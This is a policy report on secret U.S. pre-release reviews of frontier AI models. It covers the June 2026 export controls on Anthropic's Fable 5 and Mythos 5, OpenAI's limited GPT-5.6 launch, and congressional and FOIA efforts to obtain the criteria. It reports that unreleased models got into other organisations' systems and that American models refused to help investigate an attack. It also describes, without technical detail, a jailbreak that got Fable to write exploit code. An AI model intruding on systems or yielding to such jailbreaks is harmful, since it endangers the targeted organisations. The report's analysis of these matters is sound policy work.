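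Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that for drugs, cars and environmental permits, the government uses some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or experts can later examine. The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the tests classified but having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The checks would take extra time, and they would improve the accuracy of the NSA's decisions more than their predictability for developers.

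### The comparison with encryption

Michelle De Mooy accepts that governments may review powerful models before release. She proposes that these reviews work like export controls, where the government publishes triggers such as encryption key length or computing performance but keeps its assessment methods secret.

Key length suits this purpose unusually well. A key is a secret number that unlocks an encrypted message, and its length in bits determines how many possible keys an attacker might have to try. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16, and each extra bit doubles that number. An engineer chooses the length before building the product, and anyone can check it afterwards. Outsiders might guess something about the government's code-breaking from the limit it sets, but the limit doesn't reveal its methods.

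Hacking skill has no set number like key length. Developers don't choose it in advance, and they measure it by testing the model. Training compute is the closest equivalent to key length, but it is a much worse proxy for danger. De Mooy therefore suggests combining classified tests with a public screen, based on compute or capability, that officials would update. Developers whose models exceed the screen would know to expect a review, and the tests would decide its outcome.

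The Astra case suggests that a public capability screen could give a developer about four weeks' notice before release. OpenAI had its own written threshold but still had to run evaluations before it could tell that Astra might meet it. Such a screen would fail De Mooy's test of predicting coverage before training ends, but it would still be far more useful than the present arrangement to a company with no White House contacts.

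### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy wrote five questions for judging the framework. She thinks a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer all of them.

- What makes a model covered? She wants the government to publish the categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the way the NSA director reaches a decision.
- How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? She wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.
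- Who decides who gets early access? When she wrote in August, roughly 100 organisations had it, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.
- What can a developer do about a wrong decision? She proposes written reasons, with only narrow security redactions, a defined way out of a restriction and an appeal to a different authority.
- What will the public learn, and when? She asks for at least annual statistics on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction.

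The text of the order doesn't fully answer any of these questions. It names the NSA director and sets a 30-day period, but De Mooy points out that nobody has defined when the period begins or what would justify extending it.

Her second proposal would probably help developers most, because they could plan around a deadline even without knowing the threshold. But an overworked review team might run out of time and let a dangerous model through. The government could reduce that risk by using a legal power to stop the release, and it would then have to give its reasons. Her fourth proposal is harder to reconcile with a classified test, because a useful explanation of why a model failed could reveal some of what the test measured. Officials would be tempted to redact most of the explanation.

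### Whether the scheme is licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disputes that the scheme is voluntary. He calls it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, when the framework was still secret. He gives the argument in more detail in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

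Conner's case depends on the order of events. Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licence requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it broadly. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing system, but he argues that together they show developers they could lose a product if they refuse a request, and that the government therefore in effect decides when they may release a model and who gets it first.

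He also argues that secrecy makes such a power easy to abuse. In his hypothetical example, an administration gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and withholds it from the other. Without published criteria, outsiders couldn't tell this favour from a security decision. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

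The main objection is that a licence has legal force. A company that sells a drug without approval breaks the law, but a developer that skips this review doesn't, and the government would need a separate power to stop it. Developers may also have their own reasons to take part. Just Security argues that the leading companies gain from working closely with the White House, because they can help write the rules and present themselves as trusted partners while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. If so, high participation is weak evidence of coercion, and Altman's "of course" is consistent with either coercion or self-interest.

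Conner seems to be right about how a cautious developer would behave. A company that has seen a competitor lose a product will probably submit its model even if it thinks the legal risk is small, because a month's delay costs much less than a forced withdrawal. It will also tend to submit models that may not be covered, since it doesn't know the threshold and might be punished for guessing wrong. For these companies, voluntary and mandatory reviews differ mostly in what the companies could argue in court afterwards. The claim that the whole industry now needs permission is harder to establish. The best evidence would be the treatment of a major developer that declined a review, but companies don't have to disclose whether they took part, so outsiders might never hear of one.

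## The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

Adam Conner argues that federal review amounts to licensing, mainly from how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models through an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it needs an export licence for a specified item. OpenAI limited a launch at the White House's request. The government had published no criterion that either company could have checked beforehand.

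### The letter of 12 June and the shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with possible cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems.

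Researchers at Amazon, which reportedly invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government then learned of their report.

Accounts differ about what happened on Friday 12 June. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who said officials asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the problem.

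The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign person access to it, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in time, so it turned both models off that night for everyone, including American customers, although the order restricted only foreigners.

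### How Commerce lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides then talked daily. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, two weeks after the first. It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions on the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

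The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, even though Fable has the stronger safeguards. This decision makes more sense if Commerce was concerned mainly about who the users were rather than about weak safeguards, because officials could vet 100 institutions but not the general public.

A third letter lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after they began. Anthropic restored access from 1 July. It no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to more partners, but it was still coordinating with the government over which ones could have the model.

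### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies on 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked it to limit the initial release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

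OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, mentions partners "whose participation has been shared with the government." But Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). If that is accurate, officials were choosing OpenAI's first customers without having issued an order that anyone could contest.

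The closest thing to a reason came from an unnamed source, who told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Developers can learn little from that comparison about which models will be restricted. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with an earlier version of Mythos on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. But OpenAI said Sol didn't reach the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, because it found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers without building a complete working attack by itself. A company that planned its launch around that threshold wouldn't have expected a restriction.

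How much the treatment of Anthropic influenced OpenAI is unclear. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown. But Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, when the controls on Anthropic were still in force. OpenAI wrote that it accepted the limits as the best way to get to a broad release within weeks, and that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

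A later official statement supports Conner's case by making the link to export controls explicit. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. At a House hearing in July, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the executive order's voluntary path, S&P Global (2026) reported.

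### The two powers Commerce cited

Commerce has regularly used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, and public rules often follow. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the letters' extension to AI models, and to the use of those models, unprecedented.

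The letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* allows the department to impose interim controls by informing a single company that it needs a licence. But the power covers only technologies that several agencies have jointly identified through a process that must include a public comment period.

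On 18 June, four members of the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process before treating the models as an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler told the July hearing that other agencies hadn't reviewed the letter to Anthropic and didn't need to. But his explanation concerned the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give to licences, so it didn't settle whether the agencies had ever identified Anthropic's models, or frontier models in general, as an emerging technology.

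The second power comes from section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers. It allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The order to Anthropic, however, required a licence for foreign persons of every nationality, including Canadians.

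Commerce could defend that breadth as a way to stop a model from reaching China through a friendlier country. Semafor reported that officials were concerned about Mythos partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for a finding about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that ground to impose a worldwide licence requirement regardless of use.

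Anthropic had more to gain from negotiating than from applying for a licence, because the regulations require officials to review applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Exporting usually means sending something out of the country. Export-control law also recognises a "deemed export," which happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. If a company in Texas gives controlled chip designs to a French engineer on a work visa, the law treats the designs as exported to France. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

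The concept of a deemed export fits a model's parameters fairly well. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the parameters as the actual technology, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents could therefore receive a deemed export when they handle the parameters. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might keep out some researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

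Customers are in a different position. They send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, while the parameters stay where they are. Commerce had addressed similar services in three advisory opinions:

- In 2009 it concluded that selling computing capacity over the internet falls outside the regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any controlled item.
- In 2011 it confirmed that a foreign worker who maintains a cloud provider's servers doesn't thereby receive a deemed export of the customers' files, as DeButts (2014) summarises it.
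- In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security considered an online store whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it.

Mayer Brown reads the three opinions as consistently holding that remote use of cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, isn't an export. Companies have relied widely on the opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the bureau distinguished a release from "potential access" to technology in a 2016 rule.

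The essay also considers Commerce's possible reply that a foreign lab could distil a model without ever seeing its parameters, as the maker of model B did with model A. It answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat handing over that version as a deemed export. This is a good argument about what the current rules mean, but it is less persuasive about what they should be, since distillation may transfer capabilities far more easily than reverse engineering does.

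Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a model's individual answers could be exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. The theory could justify blocking certain answers to foreigners. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was in dispute.

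In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now. A bill that has passed one chamber is fairly weak evidence of what a 2018 law means, but their reading is consistent with Commerce's own opinions. The department seems to have had a reasonable case for controlling the models' parameters and a poor one for controlling how customers used them.

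### Court review and the Legion lawsuit

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court strike down a decision that is arbitrary or lacks adequate reasons. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from most of that act, including its provisions on public comment and court review. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, but courts are generally more reluctant to accept those claims. The most obvious complaint about the letter is that it gave no reasons or criterion, and the exemption makes that complaint one of the hardest to bring. A company can more easily raise the technical argument about the meaning of "export".

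Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion is an American company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, and it had been building Fable into its product. It also employs developers who work from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. In its complaint, Legion relied on its contractual right to use Fable and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under several statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

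Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials," a category, including books and films, that US sanctions law protects. The section of the 2018 act that Commerce cited forbids the department from using that section against technology the sanctions statute protects, although the Harvard Law Review essay treats this protection as limiting sanctions but not export controls. Whether an AI model belongs in the category is an open question that could matter a great deal in a future case.

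Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on the question. Courts rarely decide a novel question within 18 days, so Commerce could probably impose another short restriction on the same theory without a court testing it.

### What the first letter left out

Bloomberg obtained the first letter, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's account as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick named the two models, the legal powers, the penalties and the procedure for requesting a licence. The licence requirement would last "until further notice." He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly Shaky* notes that he didn't mention cybersecurity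 either.

It was clear which models the order covered, but nobody outside the government could tell why it covered them. The letter didn't specify what level of hacking ability was too high, what kind of jailbreak was too serious, or what change would end the restriction. Commerce may have kept its criterion secret, or it may not have had one.

Anonymous officials gave several explanations, each of which called for a different response. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, in which case Anthropic could only wait. Another blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with officials, which suggested that a more cooperative attitude would help. Anthropic would have to change partners if the concern was their links to China, or improve its safeguards if it was the jailbreak. The company had to negotiate without knowing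 which response would be enough.

### Anthropic's account and the government's

Anthropic had strong reasons to play down a flaw in its newest product, because its latest valuation was more than $900 billion and it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. There is also some reason for caution about the administration's account, because it had been in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models since early 2026. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI whom Rozenshtein quotes, gave the clearest public version of the government's case.

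| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak made possible | The "operability of a cyber weapon," according to Sacks | Finding minor flaws that weaker models could also find |
| What happened before the letter | Anthropic refused to fix Fable or withdraw it | Officials gave no details, and Anthropic never refused a fix |
| What the decision rested on | The government's own assessment of the risks, according to Kessler | Verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak |
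| What would follow for other developers | No general standard stated | The same standard would halt all new frontier models |

Anthropic has published more evidence on the seriousness of the jailbreak. It reported that weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic also says that Commerce's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

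Anthropic's first statement was incomplete. On 12 June it described the findings as known, minor vulnerabilities, and it didn't disclose until 30 June that Fable had also written attack code. Its comparison with other models also covers only the examples in Amazon's report. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, which would be much more serious. The government hasn't published test results that would show which description is right.

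Anthropic's claim about halting all new models depends on what the standard was, which the government had never stated. Anthropic was attacking the broadest version, in which Commerce would restrict any model that someone can jailbreak. Under that version the claim is correct, because no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak. Reddie (2026), a Berkeley researcher with no part in the dispute, also considers perfect resistance unattainable in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. But Commerce may have meant to restrict only some models, such as those that can be jailbroken and have exceptional hacking ability. That standard would affect only a few models at a time, and it would fit the "Mythos-like" explanation for limiting GPT-5.6.

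Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times, who saw the final letter, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The reported terms contain no figure or test that another developer could apply. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to NDTV Profit. That wording is hard to reconcile with an executive order that disclaims any approval requirement.

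### Scoring the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, so governments have no agreed point at which to act. It has started drafting a standard for judging severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it.

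The Amazon jailbreak shows why such scores would need further rules. By Anthropic's account, it would score low on the first two questions, since weaker models could do the same work and the technique was narrow. But it would probably score high on ease, because it essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Someone would have to decide how much each score counts and what total justifies a restriction. If the developers decide, they will set the limit for their own products, much as they do in the frameworks that state laws require.

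### What the restrictions cost

Many customers reach a model through other software, such as a coding tool or a sales platform, and some of that software switches automatically to the newest model. A guide on Mondaq advised businesses to find every system that might call Fable or Mythos, check which foreign employees could use it and keep records of when access stopped. Moving to a different model could require a separate legal and security review.

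Contracts gave customers limited help. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) observes that 18 days is longer than the outages for which customers usually get a credit, but often too short to let them end a contract. The law firm represented Legion, so it isn't neutral about the order, but this point doesn't depend on who was right. The firm recommends that contracts specify what happens when a government withdraws a model, and who pays.

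Foreign governments and companies had even less influence over the outcome. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Anthropic's fix, a new classifier, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary users' harmless coding and debugging more often.

Some of these problems would have followed any sudden withdrawal, even under a clear law, but the lack of a stated criterion added others. Anthropic couldn't test Fable against the government's limit before launch, although it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute. Customers couldn't estimate how long the shutdown would last. Other developers couldn't tell whether their own models might be restricted next. Just Security urged Commerce to explain publicly what the threat was, how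 to remedy it and whether other models had the same weakness.

Urgency explains why the first letter was short, but it explains much less well why the third, written after more than two weeks of daily talks, still contained no general criterion. Writing a public rule can take months, and waiting would be reckless if a jailbreak really did give strangers a working cyber weapon, so there is a reasonable case for acting first and explaining later. A Commerce spokesman cited the two weeks between the first and second letters as evidence of how quickly the department had dealt with its concerns.

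### A published category for all developers

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could keep its power to act quickly and still tell developers what to expect by using 0Y521, a temporary category for controlled items that don't yet have a permanent place on the department's list. Once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish those features in that category. For example, they could list any model that builds complete working attacks on well-protected software without human help.

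A control based on a published description of capabilities would apply to every developer whose model met the description. OpenAI could have compared its browser test results with the description and judged whether GPT-5.6 was covered before talking to the White House. The description could also cover both a fine-tuned copy of a restricted model and a model that another company distilled from it. A letter that names only the original model doesn't cover the distilled one and may not cover the fine-tuned copy.

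A published category would need to describe safeguards as well as capabilities. Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model, so a test of raw hacking ability would treat them alike, even though one refuses most dangerous requests and the other is meant for experts. Developers would also need to know how hard a model must be to jailbreak before Commerce will let the public use it. Publishing a category wouldn't settle whether remote use is an export. To settle that, Commerce would need a court to accept its reading of the 2018 act or Congress to change the law.

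## How Congress and the public tried to learn the federal criteria

After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, members of Congress, advocacy groups and a California state senator tried to find out how the federal government decides which models to restrict. By early November the government had published neither the threshold in Executive Order 14409 nor the framework for applying it.

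### What members of Congress asked

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members and their staff, said in a short note on 9 July that the order "does not define covered frontier model" and gave the agencies until 1 August to do so. The agencies had not yet finished the criterion, so they had nothing to withhold. The service also said it was unclear which organisations would develop the tests and how the agencies would pay for the new work. Because the order relies on money that Congress had already approved, the administration could start without making its case to the committees that control spending.

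Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August: Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. Their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), went to six senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff. It contained nine questions, which covered:

- the process and standards for deciding that a model is dangerous enough to restrict
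- the legal powers the administration would use and the officials who would decide
- how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a flaw that a developer can fix, and from a capability that is too dangerous
- how a company could present evidence, or ask for reconsideration or an appeal
- whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking
- whether the restrictions might push customers towards Chinese models

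The question about jailbreaks was probably the most useful to developers, since Lutnick never explained in his letters to Anthropic what kind of jailbreak was too serious. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Warner is the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), and Gillibrand also sits on it. Committee members routinely see classified material, so the need to keep tests from foreign adversaries was a poor reason to withhold the criterion from them.

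The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions harm national security, because customers who can't rely on American models will turn to Chinese ones. They noted that a Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June shutdown, but this is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons. They also noted that the company hacked by OpenAI's models had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model, because American ones refused to help. That is a drawback of strict safeguards, but it supports the senators' argument only if developers made the safeguards too strict because they didn't know what the government wanted.

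The administration doesn't appear to have published an answer, though it may have replied privately or in a classified briefing. Gold (2026) reported on 6 October, in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, that two Democratic senators had written to ask how much influence industry had on the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and without the final text nobody else can judge whether it favours them.

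Jim Banks and Todd Young, both Republican senators from Indiana, also asked for more oversight, but they seem to have been more concerned with what companies were doing than with how officials judged those companies. Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 5 August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their unreleased models had got into other organisations' systems. He wanted the government to have a better view of unreleased models, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). Young pressed the White House in September and warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids, as Gold (2026) reported in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*.

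This difference mattered because Republicans controlled both chambers. A letter from minority senators has no legal force, and a committee normally needs its chair or a majority vote to issue a subpoena. House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred voluntary commitments by the companies, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

Congress got some answers about the Anthropic restrictions when Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department testified at the July House hearing. The best-documented briefing on the framework is the one the White House gave to AI companies on 4 August. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that officials planned to share the details only with participating companies, which would leave policymakers guessing.

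### Requests from outside Congress

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. Semafor reported that the signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which generally want less regulation, and Public Citizen, which generally wants more. They would probably disagree about what the framework should contain, but none could debate its contents without the text. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the secrecy contrary to the rule of law.

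Secrecy could also defeat the scheme's purpose. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew little about. Meanwhile, officials had told companies of their plan to hold a public event to promote the framework.

According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that its security tests could contain classified information. That is a reason to withhold the tests, but not the whole framework.

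State legislators have the same difficulty as members of Congress and fewer ways to get an answer. California state senator Josh Becker described it in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026), a sworn statement supporting a lawsuit over the framework. He had voted for Senate Bill 813, which would set up a voluntary system in which independent organisations check AI models against published standards. Becker explained that legislators had to decide whether the state's standards should copy, add to or depart from the federal ones, but "no member of the Legislature is permitted to read the federal framework." They also had to consider that federal officials might claim federal policy overrides the state's.

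Becker isn't a neutral witness, because he supported the bill and the lawsuit, but his problem exists whether or not either was a good idea. If the federal tests already cover a model's ability to break into computer networks, California might want its own organisations to test for something else. Without seeing the framework, the state could pay for duplicate tests or leave a gap that everyone assumes somebody else has filled.

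### The records lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which can withhold them only under nine exemptions. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) to four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the text of the framework, its legal basis, the names of the participating companies, and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse through which the government and industry share information about software flaws.

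Protect Democracy asked the agencies to expedite its requests, and the law gave them ten days to decide whether to do so. On the tenth day, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources," according to a sworn statement filed by Protect Democracy (2026). Slow replies are normal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of FOIA requests reached a record high in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request.

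Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that neither Congress nor the public had seen the rules, and that Congress can't meaningfully oversee a programme without knowing its terms. The allegation doesn't prove that no member of Congress had seen the rules, because the group may not have known about any classified briefings. The group said it wasn't asking for the classified tests or the threshold, so even a complete victory would reveal how the review works but not how good at hacking a model has to be before the government treats it as covered.

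The group asked the court to order the release of the records by 30 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the records would lose their value within weeks, because each new model goes through the review before anyone can examine the rules. The legal protections for companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE were due to expire the same day, and a senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. If the records were not released by then, members of Congress would have to vote on extending the protections without knowing the terms on which companies took part.

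In mid-September Protect Democracy and the government agreed on a narrower request. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its reply of 30 October came with an index describing each record it had withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the reply and the index, which Protect Democracy had posted online. The agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and wouldn't release any part of them.

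| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, and the government wrote that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security." But in August, a White House official had described the framework as unclassified while defending keeping it private. The official may have been wrong, or the framework may have been classified later. The government had also shown it to a large group of companies, which makes it harder to believe that every sentence in its seven pages must be withheld. Still, Exemption 1 may be the government's strongest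 argument, because judges usually defer to it on national security.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with federal agencies. Some of the messages to developers might contain such information. The argument looks weaker for the framework, which the government wrote itself, unless the text includes details that companies supplied.

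Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. The government argued that its lists of partners came from customer lists that developers had submitted in confidence. That is a reasonable argument for withholding customers' names, but it wouldn't justify withholding the criteria officials used to choose among them.

Exemption 5 protects privileged communications, such as legal advice, discussions before a decision and some communications with the president. It fits a draft executive order well but a finished framework less well, because courts have long refused to let agencies use the privilege for internal discussions to hide rules they actually apply. The privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington, in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State*, rejected that privilege for an unclassified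 presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely. Protect Democracy could argue that the case for the privilege is even weaker for a framework shown to Meta and Nvidia.

No judge appears to have ruled on these exemptions by early November, but the index still revealed a little about how the scheme works. From 25 June, officials were telling developers in writing which partners could have early access. That was more than a month before the date on the framework and a day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6. The practice fits Sam Altman's account of customer-by-customer approval. The only record the government offered on its legal authority was the draft order, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers. Nobody seems to have written a separate explanation of the framework's legal basis, though the search may have missed one. The index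 also listed no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

These exemptions limit what the public can get, but the act does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. The Justice Department reads this as covering requests from either chamber or its committees, but not from individual members. If a committee demanded the same seven pages, the government would need another ground for refusing, such as executive privilege.

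### Whether members have been told

Legislators may be unable to apply or check a federal criterion because nobody has told them what it is, because they can't verify the technical claims behind it, or because officials haven't settled on one. These problems can occur together, but each needs a different remedy.

There is fairly strong evidence that most members of Congress haven't been told the criteria. Senators with access to classified information were still asking basic questions in August, and two others were asking about the framework in October. Members don't need a security clearance to see classified information, although their staff do, so classification alone doesn't explain this. In practice, the executive branch decides which members to brief on a sensitive programme. The law requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of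 intelligence activities, but it is debatable whether testing a company's product counts as one, even when the NSA does it.

A simple remedy could be a closed briefing where officials give a few committees the seven-page framework and the threshold. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, wrote after Trump signed the order that confidence in the process would depend on balancing national security against transparency and congressional oversight. A closed briefing would provide some of that oversight without publishing anything that could help an attacker.

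### Whether members could check the technical claims

A briefing would be less useful if members had to take every technical claim on trust. Determining how serious the jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable model was, for example, required reproducing it, running the same test on other models and judging how much the results would help a skilled attacker. No congressional office is set up to do this. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that testing a model's cyber capabilities will rarely be straightforward even for the agencies.

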